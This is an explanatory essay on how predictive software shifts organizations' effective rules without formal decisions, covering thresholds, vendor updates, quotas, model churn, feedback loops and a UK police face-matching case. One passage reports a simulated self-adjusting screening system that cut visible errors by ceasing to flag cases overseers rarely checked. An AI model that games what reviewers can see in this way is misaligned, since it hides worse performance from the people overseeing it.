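# How delegating to AI lets organizations change their rules without ever deciding to

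## What does it mean for a rule to change without a decision?

Organizations that decide large numbers of cases work from written rules, such as a benefits office's statute and manual, an insurer's policy terms or a police force's codes of practice. Each has a procedure for changing the text, such as a vote, a consultation or an authorized signature. Over the past few decades, many of these organizations have handed part of the work to software, and more recently to software that makes predictions about people. Part of the rule then consists of settings, such as a cut-off score or a default option, which staff can adjust without changing the text. The effect of a setting can also shift even if nobody adjusts it, because the incoming cases have changed. Either way, the organization ends up treating people differently under the same written rule, and nobody has gone through the procedure for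 changing it.

### An invented agency

Suppose a benefits agency has a written rule that staff investigate a claim "where there is reasonable suspicion" of fraud. It receives 100,000 claims a year, too many for staff to read closely, so it buys a system that compares each claim with past ones and gives it a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. Every claim that scores above a threshold of 0.8 goes to an investigator. The pipeline is the whole process, from the claimant's form through the score to the investigator's finding.

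In the first year, 2,000 of 100,000 claims score above 0.8, a flag rate of 2%. Investigators find fraud in 1,200 of them. The other 800 are false positives, claims the system flagged wrongly. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is therefore 60%. It doesn't account for fraud among the 98,000 claims that nobody investigated, so an agency can have high precision and still miss most fraud.

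*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, observes that flagging tools like the one in this example determine which cases get attention and leave the outcome to staff. But the written rule is also about attention, since it governs when an investigation may start. In practice, a score above 0.8 has come to stand for "reasonable suspicion".

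The agency now has two rules. The written rule is the standard as law, policy or published terms state it. The effective rule is the standard the agency applies, which an observer can infer from which claims it sends to an investigator. In the first year, the effective rule is roughly "investigate claims of a kind that turn out fraudulent six times in ten". That may be a good reading of reasonable suspicion, but the number 0.8 appears nowhere in the written rule, so someone had to choose it.

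Such thresholds usually come from the organization's budget or from weighing the harm of false positives against the harm of missed cases, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Neither involves interpreting the phrase "reasonable suspicion", so an agency with forty investigators and one with eighty could easily end up with different thresholds under identical texts. Sometimes the origin is unclear. Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores for people awaiting trial, and Liu and colleagues note in a footnote that they could not tell how thresholds were chosen for a widely circulated matrix that turns these scores into recommendations.

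### Drift, hidden decisions and the case in between

Suppose that by the third year the agency is investigating 5,000 claims a year and finding fraud in 1,500 of them. Precision has halved to 30%, and the agency now investigates 3,500 people with honest claims each year, up from 800. The wording of the rule has not changed. Several sequences of events would produce these figures.

Perhaps nobody changed anything, but more claimants took up work with earnings that vary from week to week. The system had learned from older claims to treat such earnings as a sign of fraud, so honest claims began to score above 0.8. This is drift, a change in the effective rule that nobody chose.

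Or the agency hired more investigators, and a manager lowered the threshold to 0.65 to keep them busy. This is a hidden decision, because the manager chose the new rule by changing a software setting, and the people responsible for the written rule never considered it.

Or an engineer at the vendor released a new version of the model that gives higher scores across the board, so a claim that used to score 0.7 now scores 0.82, above the agency's threshold of 0.8. The engineer's choice was probably sensible by engineering standards, but the engineer had no authority over the agency's policy and may not have known that 0.8 stood in for a legal phrase. This is a middle case, hard to classify because someone made a decision that changed the rule without deciding about the rule itself.

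A claimant cannot tell these histories apart, and neither can a director who sees only the annual totals.

Homelessness services in the United States are a real example of the middle case. The federal housing department required cities to standardize how they assess people and to house the most vulnerable first. Many cities adopted a free questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, from the organization OrgCode. As Liu and colleagues recount, the tool never received the resources to support its use at that scale, later evaluations found worse outcomes for some groups, and OrgCode announced that cities should phase it out. The department had set the priority, but who counted as most vulnerable depended in practice on the questions and scoring of a tool whose makers had no authority over any city's housing policy.

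A change that a customer experiences as drift can also be a deliberate decision by its supplier. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on language models that customers reach through a provider's servers, uses "version drift" for changes in how the provider delivers a model, such as changes to its safety filters or default settings. The provider makes these changes alone. The sensible test of whether a customer's rule changed without a decision is therefore whether anyone with authority over that rule chose the result.

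Three questions help to sort such cases:

- Who changed what?
- Who could see the change?
- Which procedure for changing rules did they skip?

*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), an opinion piece by a data scientist, describes a possible example of a rule changing without a decision. Disability examiners who make initial decisions for the US Social Security Administration must use a program called eCAT, which leads them through a five-step evaluation set out in a regulation. In version 9.0, the agency reconfigured the program so that examiners could no longer inadvertently base a determination on Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00.

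The agency changed which lines of reasoning its examiners could follow on screen without changing the regulation. It issued an administrative message about the change, but a court reviewing a claim sees the standardized explanation that eCAT generates, which contains no trace of the lines of reasoning the program blocks. Talbert argues that some design changes of this sort should go through the public notice and comment that US agencies must usually provide before adopting a binding rule.

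The example is milder than the article's title suggests, though. If examiners had been using the provision by mistake, the new configuration may have brought practice closer to the regulation. A hidden decision can be correct, but few people outside the agency can check whether this one was.

### Policy drift

The idea that a rule's effect can change while the rule stays the same is older than prediction software. Its best-known statement comes from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) argued that colleagues who thought the American welfare state had survived decades of attack, because Congress had repealed few of its programs, were looking only at formal changes. He used "drift" for changes in how a policy operates, or in its effects, that happen without significant change to its structure, typically because society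 has changed around it. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) mentions a simple example: a minimum wage that legislators have not tied to inflation, which buys less every year although the figure in the statute stays the same.

Hacker's own extended example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a federal law on pensions and other workplace benefits. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Until then, only the states had regulated private health insurance, and most plans belonged to independent insurers that pooled medical risks across many firms. Companies rushed to finance their own plans so they could escape state rules and stop sharing risks with other firms. When states later tried to extend coverage to the growing number of uninsured people, the clause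 was a growing obstacle because it now applied to far more of the insurance market, even though its wording had not changed.

Employers and their allies in this example lobbied to keep the clause as it was, and Hacker stresses that much policy drift happens this way, with someone seeing the gap open and working to stop anyone from closing it. Galvin and Hacker add that drift does not need active blocking, because legislators may lack the votes or have other priorities. Policy drift in Hacker's sense therefore covers both neglect and obstruction. The definition of drift given above is narrower because it covers only movement that nobody chose, which is closer to the usage in information systems research that *Auditing a Moving Target* describes. If the director of the invented agency sees that precision has fallen to 30% and leaves the threshold alone because high investigation numbers look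 good in the annual report, the movement that began as drift is now the director's choice.

Hacker also describes a counterpart to the hidden decision, "conversion", the political scientist Kathleen Thelen's term for redirecting an existing policy to new purposes from the inside. Hacker expects conversion where formal change is hard and the policy leaves wide discretion to those who run it, and drift where formal change is hard and discretion is narrow. A rough prediction for the agency is that a manager who wants more investigations will probably lower the threshold, which takes a minute, rather than amend the written rule, which might take a year. The comparison is limited because Hacker's examples unfold over decades, while a new model version can change an effective rule overnight.

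### From front-line officials to system designers

Hacker explains how a fixed rule can change its effect, but says little about who holds discretion once software applies the rule. Bovens and Zouridis had already addressed that subject in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), which follows the Dutch student grants office from the days when its officials knew most applicants personally and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. Those officials had enormous leeway. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Officials might give a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. No legislature had enacted that reduction, so the rules applied in practice could clearly drift without computers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance"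 describes one way organizations come to accept such drift.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first only stored records and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, software produced the decisions, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. Speeding fines became automated too. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Afterwards, cameras recorded the offence and a central agency sent a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances.

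Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to the people who design the systems, who choose definitions, give vague terms a precise meaning and decide how one agency's records feed into another's. In the student grants system, the designers coded one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which the administrative court rejected. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's automated sorting of visa applications, similarly argues that algorithms often shift discretion between people and stages without removing it.

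Neither Dutch case is a pure example of a rule changing without a decision. The Netherlands passed a new student finance law and formally moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. Politicians and administrators approved the regulations and the computer budgets. But according to Bovens and Zouridis, there was never an explicit debate on whether the overall transformation was desirable.

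By 2014 software was deciding 77% of Dutch child benefit applications and some 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. In their later paper *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that the decision rules in both systems were "virtually untraceable". The programs had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not isolate the rules from the rest of the process. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes improvements. They have no formal decision-making authority, but in practice they steer much of the software's development. Managers still approve each proposal, so the formal chain of authority is intact. It is harder to establish whether a manager who approves a small technical improvement knows that it also alters a rule. Zouridis and colleagues also credit these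 systems with faster and more equitable processing, free of the prejudices of individual officials.

The Dutch systems mostly applied rules that people had already written down. The chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, distinguishes this kind of automation from two others: software that learns to imitate officials' past judgments, and software that finds its own patterns for predicting an outcome. The chapter, drawing on the legal scholar Danielle Citron, warns that even programmers who only translate an existing policy into code may have to fill its gaps themselves, and so take over the authority to define it. The invented agency's system instead learned from data which claims look like fraud, so nobody there ever wrote down what makes a claim suspicious.

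### Prediction systems as policy

Recent work in computer science has come round to treating such systems as policies in their own right. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, break the process into steps. Let $X$ be what the agency knows about a claimant, $R(X)$ the score and $t$ the threshold. The system's assessment is

$$\hat{Y} = \mathbb{I}[R(X) > t],$$

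which equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not. Then comes the decision $D$, what staff do about the claim, and later the outcome $Y$. The framework adds one more symbol, $Z$, for the policy change that an organization makes when it introduces the system at all. On this view the agency changed its policy on the day it switched the system on, well before any drift or any lowered threshold.

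That makes a rule change hard to measure. Developers usually test a system by comparing its predictions with outcomes, which leaves out $D$ and $Z$, the parts that show how the organization treats people. New York City, for example, publishes extensive evaluations of the tool it uses to assess people awaiting trial. But Raji and colleagues point out that it does not publish how judges' release decisions vary with the score. The evaluations show outsiders how well the tool predicts, but not what the effective rule for release is or whether it has changed.

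## By what routes can the applied standard move while the written rule stands still?

A small statistical model of the benefits agency lets us calculate how far each kind of change moves its effective rule. The model again has 100,000 claims, but 2% of them are fraudulent, and scores run on an open-ended scale instead of from 0 to 1. Honest claims score 0 on average and fraudulent ones score 2, and each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates all the honest claims from all the fraudulent ones.

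Write $t$ for the threshold, $\pi$ for the share of claims that are fraudulent and $\Phi(x)$ for the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Then

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi\,[1-\Phi(t-2)] + (1-\pi)\,[1-\Phi(t)]$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,[1-\Phi(t-2)]}{\text{flag rate}}$$

The share of fraudulent claims that score above the threshold is $1-\Phi(t-2)$, and the share of honest claims that do is $1-\Phi(t)$. At a threshold of 2.0, the system flags 1,000 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims (50%) and about 2,230 of the 98,000 honest ones (2.3%). The flag rate is 3.2% and precision is 31%. The phrase "reasonable suspicion" appears in neither formula, so a change in the threshold, the share of fraud or the two curves can change who gets investigated without any change to that wording.

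### Lowering the threshold or raising the scores

The simplest route is for a manager to lower the threshold, as British police did with a face-matching system. If the agency lowers its threshold to 1.5, it flags about 6,550 honest claims and 1,380 fraudulent ones. It catches 380 more frauds than before but investigates about 4,300 more honest people, and the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent falls to 17%.

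If the threshold stays at 2.0 but a vendor's update adds 0.5 to every score, the system flags the same claims as it would have with a threshold of 1.5 before the update, because only the gap between score and threshold matters. The agency's records still show a threshold of 2.0. This score shift can have as large an effect as any deliberate change of threshold.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how updates to a commercial model changed which texts exceeded a fixed cut-off. The model, Perspective API, rates how toxic a text is on a scale from 0 to 1. By September 2020, other researchers had used it to score the openings of nearly 100,000 sentences, counting an opening as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023 with the same cut-off, and the number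 of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Around 10,000 texts were no longer counted as toxic, while only 232 were newly counted. The newer scores may be better, since the operators retrain the model to correct weaknesses and biases. But the operators also tell users that they cannot announce every update, so a forum that removed everything above 0.5 could have become much more permissive without its moderators knowing.

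*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, had described the general problem. People often set thresholds by hand, so when a model updates on new data, the old threshold may no longer be valid. The paper also warned about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its makers knowing, so nobody can tell the people who run them that the scores are about to change.

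Suppliers may even consider it a feature that clients don't know how a score is produced. *zScore-N* (2026) describes a service that rates the reputation of cryptocurrency wallets, where a neural network replaces a formula while the score range and the interface stay the same. A client, according to the paper, "does not need to know which mechanism produced" the score. This is good software engineering, because clients don't have to rewrite anything. The supplier also compares the distribution of scores with that of the previous release, which would probably catch a uniform rise of 0.5. A client with its own threshold would have to trust the supplier to notice the change and tell it.

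OpenAI is more direct about the consequences, telling developers in the *Moderation* guide to its content classifier that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". One such upgrade, announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, calibrated the scores to reflect how likely a text is to belong to a category. A customer who kept an old cut-off of 0.7 may well have been applying a different standard after the upgrade.

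### A change in the base rate

Precision can fall even if neither the agency nor its vendor does anything. Suppose fraud drops from 2% of claims to 1%, perhaps because a publicity campaign worked. At the old threshold of 2.0, the system flags 500 fraudulent claims and about 2,250 honest ones, so precision is 18%, almost as low as after the threshold cut.

The reason is easiest to see in odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\Phi(t-2)}{1-\Phi(t)}$$

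The last fraction is about 22 at a threshold of 2.0. It measures how much a flag should raise an investigator's suspicion, and it depends only on the system. The fraction before it is the odds of fraud before anyone looks at the score, which have fallen from 1:49 to 1:99. The same flag therefore implies about half the odds of fraud that it used to.

The effect is severe when true cases are very rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of software that sorts warnings about cyberattacks, cites measurements from one large organization where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. If fraud were that rare at the agency, the same model and threshold would flag 5 fraudulent claims and about 2,270 honest ones.

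It's debatable whether the applied standard has changed in such a case. An engineer could fairly say that only circumstances have changed, because the agency still investigates every claim above 2.0 and no others. But the written rule requires reasonable suspicion, and a score of 2.0 now gives weaker grounds for suspicion than it did. In that respect the threshold resembles Hacker's example of a minimum wage that loses value to inflation.

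The two falls in precision affect the agency's flag rate differently. Lowering the threshold raised the rate from 3.2% to 7.9%, which an agency that monitors it would notice. The fall in fraud lowered the rate from 3.2% to 2.8%, which looks like an uneventful year.

### Quotas

A staffing budget can also take the form of a quota. If the agency tells investigators to take the 5% of claims with the highest scores, it sets a threshold without stating it. In the model, that threshold is about 1.76, and about 1,190 of the 5,000 flagged claims are fraudulent, a precision of 24%. If the agency hires more people and takes the top 10%, the threshold falls to about 1.36 and precision to 15%. The agency would probably record this as a staffing decision, but it would now investigate a claimant with a score of 1.5, whom it would have passed over under the old budget.

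A quota protects the agency from a uniform score shift, because adding 0.5 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes the threshold sensitive to almost everything else. If fraud drops to 1% and the quota stays at 5%, the implied threshold falls to about 1.70, and investigators find fraud in only 12% of the cases they investigate. If the agency can handle only 5,000 investigations and the number of claims grows by half, the threshold rises to about 1.98, so each claimant's chance of investigation depends on how many other people claim. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) makes the same point about hospitals, where a cap on referrals means the best threshold generally changes with the number of patients.

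Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, give a formula for the threshold an organization ends up with when it has both priorities and a limited staff:

$$t^* = \max(t_C,\ t_{\text{free}})$$

Here $t_C$ is the lowest threshold that staff can handle, and $t_{\text{free}}$ is the one the organization would choose with unlimited capacity, after weighing missed cases, false alarms and differences between groups. Suppose the agency's directors settle on 1.5. With staff for 5% of claims, the threshold is 1.76, so the directors' choice has no effect. With staff for 10%, capacity would allow 1.36, but the threshold is 1.5 because the directors don't want it any looser. Singh and colleagues tried many combinations of priorities and capacity limits on three datasets, and capacity determined the threshold in over 80% of the combinations. They picked the combinations themselves,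 so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real organizations, but it does suggest that a published statement of priorities can be a poor guide to the rule in force.

Other recent work recommends adjusting the threshold for flagging people to staff capacity. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, study services where software flags people, some of those people ask for help, and staff help as many as they can. In their example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking unprompted and a 60% chance if flagged. Flagging the top 40% produces 30 requests on average. If staff can serve 40 people, ten places go unused, and flagging the top 60% would be better. If staff can serve only 10, and they serve requests in random order, people with little need can take places from people with more, and flagging the top 30% would be better. In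 a simulation based on sepsis warnings from eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit achieved by the best threshold.

This is sound advice for a screening program that wants to help as many sick people as possible. It works poorly for the benefits agency, because hiring an investigator doesn't make any claimant more suspicious. An agency that followed it would change the standard it applies every time it changed its staffing.

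### Retraining that changes who is flagged

All the routes so far alter a total that somebody could in principle be watching. Retraining can leave every total alone and still change the outcome for particular people. Engineers call this predictive churn, the share of cases on which the old and new versions of a model disagree. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, define it for models $h_A$ and $h_B$ on a set of cases $S$ as

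$$C(h_A,h_B) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{I}[h_A(x_i)\neq h_B(x_i)].$$

Suppose the old model is right 90% of the time and the new one 91%. At best, the new model keeps every correct answer and fixes errors in 1% of cases, so churn, the share of cases where the two models give different answers, is 1%. At worst, it fixes all of the old model's errors, which are 10% of cases, and makes new errors in another 9%. Churn is then 19% for the same gain in accuracy.

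Suppose the agency's retrained model produces the same two bell curves, and the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.9 within each group. The threshold is still 2.0, and the system still flags about 2,230 honest and 1,000 fraudulent claims. But around 920 of the honest claims and 140 of the fraudulent ones have dropped off the list, and equal numbers of each have replaced them. Only 2.1% of all claims have moved on or off the list, but the system flags so few claims that a third of the people under investigation are new.

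Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that changing the data used to train neural networks flipped some predictions while barely changing overall performance. Training on all of a credit dataset instead of half of it flipped 5.0% of predictions, and the same change flipped 4.2% on a set of US mortgage data. Changing only 5% of the training data flipped 2.9% of the credit predictions and 0.7% of the mortgage predictions.

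Retraining a model can change its decisions even without new data. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained models 100 times on the same 500 simulated patients, changing only the random numbers used in training. For patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the estimates from their larger neural network spread over about 14 percentage points, while its accuracy varied by about a tenth of a point. Decisions flipped mostly for people near the threshold. Logistic regression, a simpler method, gave identical answers every time when fitted with a procedure that involves no randomness. On real data from heart attack patients, much of the neural networks' variation lay well above the treatment threshold, so it would have changed fewer decisions than the spread of estimates suggests.

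Random churn of this kind arguably leaves the standard as strict as it was and changes which people near the cutoff fall on each side. These changes can also be systematic. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) used records of 78,475 emergency department visits to simulate a common kind of update. One model predicted hospital admission from facts such as age and vital signs. Another also used laboratory results, which about one patient in six did not yet have. Each model put the 20% of patients it rated highest-risk on an alert list.

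The model with laboratory results was better by the usual measures. It flagged 38.4% of the patients the hospital later admitted, against 35.9% for a model retrained on the old inputs, and a larger share of its alerts were correct. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it flagged 4.2%, against 18.8% for the retrained model. Doctors order fewer tests, on average, for patients who seem less ill, and the model, trained on that pattern, ranked untested patients lower. The drop was about as large at a second hospital.

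Both lists were the same length, so nobody watching the flag rate would have noticed a change. Yet the effective rule had shifted from something like "look first at the patients who seem sickest" to something closer to "look first at the sickest patients who have had a blood test". A fixed cut-off did not prevent this either. At a cut-off where the retrained model flagged 20.0% of patients, the model with laboratory results flagged 23.2% and caught only 5.8% of the admitted patients who had no results. Siddappa and colleagues found that setting separate thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results restored the catch rate for the untested to 18.7%, with almost no loss in overall performance. However, a hospital would have to know about the problem before it could make that change.

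### Learning from past decisions

A system that learns from the results of its own decisions can change the rule it applies without any outside change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of research on such feedback loops, gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant more interest because its model predicts a default. The higher payments help cause the default, so the model looks right. In other loops, acting on a useful prediction makes the model look wrong. If a hospital follows up with patients its model predicts will return, fewer of them do. A third pattern is selective data, as when a lender has repayment records only for the people it lent to.

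The agency has the third problem. It finds 1,000 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and never investigates the other 1,000, which the old model scored low. If it files all cleared claims as honest and trains the next model on its files, those 1,000 are labeled honest in the training data. The new model then learns that 1% of claims are fraudulent and that all fraud resembles the fraud the agency already catches.

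Policing is the best-known case. *AI Governance in Higher Education*, a paper on teaching AI governance, summarizes work by Ensign and colleagues (2018) on feedback loops in which a police department sends more officers to a neighborhood where crime is forecast, those officers make more arrests, and the arrests seem to confirm the forecast.

Feedback loops can loosen a rule as easily as they tighten it, depending on which mistakes staff see. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a system that screens credit cases and adjusts its own instructions. Analysts reviewed every case it flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, a realistic division of labor, so they saw all the false positives and very few of the misses. The regulator then reinterpreted the rule, which meant the system was flagging too many cases. When the system could adopt any adjustment that reduced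 visible errors, it cut false positives mainly by ceasing to flag cases. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs, it missed about 80% on average, while its false-positive rate was as low as a perfectly updated system's.

With the same 5% check at the agency and a threshold of 2.0, staff would see 2,230 false positives but only about 50 of the 1,000 missed frauds. Software that minimized the total number of visible errors would raise the threshold to about 4.4, where the system catches roughly 15 of 2,000 frauds. If staff could see every miss, minimizing errors would put the threshold at about 2.95, and the system would catch some 340 frauds. That is still a small share, but the further drop from 340 to 15 happens only because staff don't see most of the misses.

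Akhtyamov's simulation searched randomly over possible edits, without a language model, and a test on past cases prevented harmful changes. With that test in place, the system accepted 144 changes, and none increased errors on cases held back for checking. But the test worked only after somebody had relabeled the past cases under the new interpretation, because every correct change looked like a mistake under the old labels.

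### Vendor defaults and tolerances that add up

An organization's rule sometimes begins as a vendor's default setting. Suppose the vendor chose 2.0 as the default threshold after testing the system on claims of which 10% were fraudulent. It would have measured a precision of 71% and could honestly advertise that figure, but the same threshold gives the agency a precision of 31%. Liu and colleagues warn that buyers often cannot rely on vendors' performance figures because the vendor's population or task differs from their own. They cite an outside evaluation of Epic's widely used sepsis warning system, in which the system missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

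A default can also hide the threshold altogether. Along with its scores, OpenAI's classifier returns a yes or no on whether a text is potentially harmful. OpenAI recommends treating the results as signals for the customer's own policy. A customer could instead save time by blocking everything marked yes, but the standard it applies would then change whenever OpenAI changed the threshold.

Tolerances are a slower route. Most pipelines have several stages, and the people in charge of each accept small errors in their own part. Suppose the agency's pipeline has three stages. One team matches claims with income records, the vendor supplies the model, and another team converts the model's output into the final score. Each may change its part without approval as long as scores move by no more than 0.2. A single rise of 0.2 increases the number of flagged claims from about 3,230 to 4,680. Three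 such rises add 0.6 to scores, which nearly triples the number to about 9,370 and cuts precision to 15%, even though every team has stayed within its limit. This is the worst case, since independent errors would often cancel out, but it is more likely if all three teams are under the same pressure, such as pressure to miss less fraud.

Tolerances can also add up over time. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the test accepted a change that spoiled up to 0.5% of the current version's correct answers if it significantly reduced the kind of error it was meant to fix. Because each change is compared with the version just before it, ten changes could in principle spoil almost 5% of the original correct answers. This did not happen, partly because the runs averaged fewer than two accepted changes each. The 0.5% limit was also strict enough to block the correct repair in half of the runs in the hardest setting.

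### What a settings file records

An auditor checking whether the standard the agency applies had changed might start with the system's settings file. How much the file shows depends heavily on how the standard changed.

| What happened | Trace in the agency's settings file | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Manager lowers the threshold | Old and new values, if the agency keeps past versions | Not needed |
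| Quota rises from 5% to 10% | The quota, but not the threshold it implies | Stored scores |
| Quota stays the same while claims or fraud change | None | Stored scores |
| Vendor's update shifts scores or reshuffles claims | A version number at most | Both versions run on the same claims |
| Fraud becomes rarer | None | Investigators' findings |
| System learns from its own past decisions | None, or a series of small automatic edits | Random checks of cleared claims |
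| Agency relies on a vendor's default | Often none, since nobody entered a value | Vendor's documentation |
| Small tolerances add up | Separate entries for each stage, with no total | A test of the whole pipeline |

According to OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for its classifier, customers can request either a dated model from September 2024 or one called "latest". A customer who names the dated model has to edit the settings file to move to a new one, but an upgrade to "latest" requires no change to the file.

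The entry for a lowered threshold is the clearest in the table, and even that is only a number. Sculley and colleagues complain that engineers tend to treat settings as an afterthought, and that systems store them as bare numbers without indicating whether one is, say, a decision threshold. Someone reading the agency's file would learn that 2.0 had become 1.5, but not that the number stood for "reasonable suspicion".

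## What happened when British police moved a face-matching threshold?

In autumn 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold of a national face-matching system, then restored the old one a month later. The guidance on how officers may use the system stayed the same, and the public learned of both changes only in December 2025. The evidence is unusually good because a laboratory had measured what the software does at different thresholds, and journalists later obtained police papers on the effect of the change.

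### How a search works

The Police National Database lets forces across the UK share records. It went live in 2011, after an inquiry into the murder of two schoolgirls recommended a national intelligence system. Face search was added in 2013, using software bought by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photos, which police take of people they detain.

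An officer starts with a probe image, which is a picture of someone the police want to identify. It is often a still from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. The software scores how similar that face is to the face in each custody photo and returns a list of candidates, best match first. One setting limits the number of candidates, and the other, the threshold, is the similarity score a photo must exceed to appear on the list. If no photo scores above the threshold, the list is empty.

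A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who also reviews it. Under police guidance, the result is intelligence, a lead that officers must corroborate before acting on it. The threshold sets how closely a person's old custody photo must resemble a suspect before the police consider that person.

### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned tests of the software in winter 2023, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory took photos of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It mixed them with about 180,000 real custody photos from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

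In 3,513 searches, the database contained a custody-style photo of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked that photo first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left the volunteer's photo out, so any candidate was a false positive. The threshold matters most in these searches, because without one the software always returns a candidate.

The table converts the laboratory's percentages into numbers per 1,000 searches.

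| Threshold | Person in database: right face returned | Person not in database: wrong face returned | Same, Black women | Same, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 385 | 32 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 716 | 149 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 raises correct identification only from 91.9% to 99.8%, while the false positive rate rises from 0.0% to 32.6%. Most of the gain comes from lowering it to 0.85, where the software finds 97.4% of the people who are in the database and returns a wrong face in 0.2% of searches for people who aren't.

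At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The ratio of almost 100 to 1 between Black and white women is uncertain. The test included 60 Black women, and the standard error on their rate implies a plausible range of roughly 5% to 15%. The rate for white women is probably based on a single search. The broader pattern is more certain, because the laboratory found a statistically significant difference between white people and a combined group of Black and Asian people.

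A higher threshold reduces bias by some measures but not others. Black women's false positive rate is about five times white women's at 0.70, and the ratio is much larger at 0.80. But the difference between the two rates shrinks from 57 percentage points at 0.70 to about 10 at 0.80 and about 1 at 0.85. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false positives for every group, and most of all for Black women, even though those that remain are distributed more unevenly.

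These errors put people whose photos are in the database at risk, usually people of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated the demographic mix of the wrong faces if probe images followed police arrest figures. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the list at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong faces. The real shares will differ because the actual database doesn't hold equal numbers of people from each group.

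The overall rates also don't carry over directly to police work. The test photos were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while real probe images can be blurred or taken from a bad angle. The laboratory warned that image quality shifts the scores, so police may need to tune the threshold to the images they use. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the test one, so each probe image is compared with far more strangers who might resemble the person in it.

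### A month at the higher threshold

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstruct the events from police documents. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a laboratory review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. Forces complained about getting fewer "investigative leads", and the order was withdrawn the following month.

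The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that means 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change significantly reduced the impact of bias, but also recorded complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

Those two percentages don't tell us how many real suspects the police lost. Let $m$ be the share of searches in which the person really is in the database, $T$ the proportion of those searches that return the right face, and $F$ the proportion of all other searches that return a wrong one. Then, roughly,

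$$\text{share of searches with a possible match} = mT + (1-m)F.$$

Suppose real probe images were as good as the laboratory's and the higher threshold was 0.90, where $T$ is 0.919 and $F$ is zero. A match rate of 14% would then mean that about 15% of searches were for people in the database. Correct matches could account for about 15 of the original 56 percentage points. The other 41 would be searches that had returned only wrong people, so raising the threshold would mostly have removed false leads.

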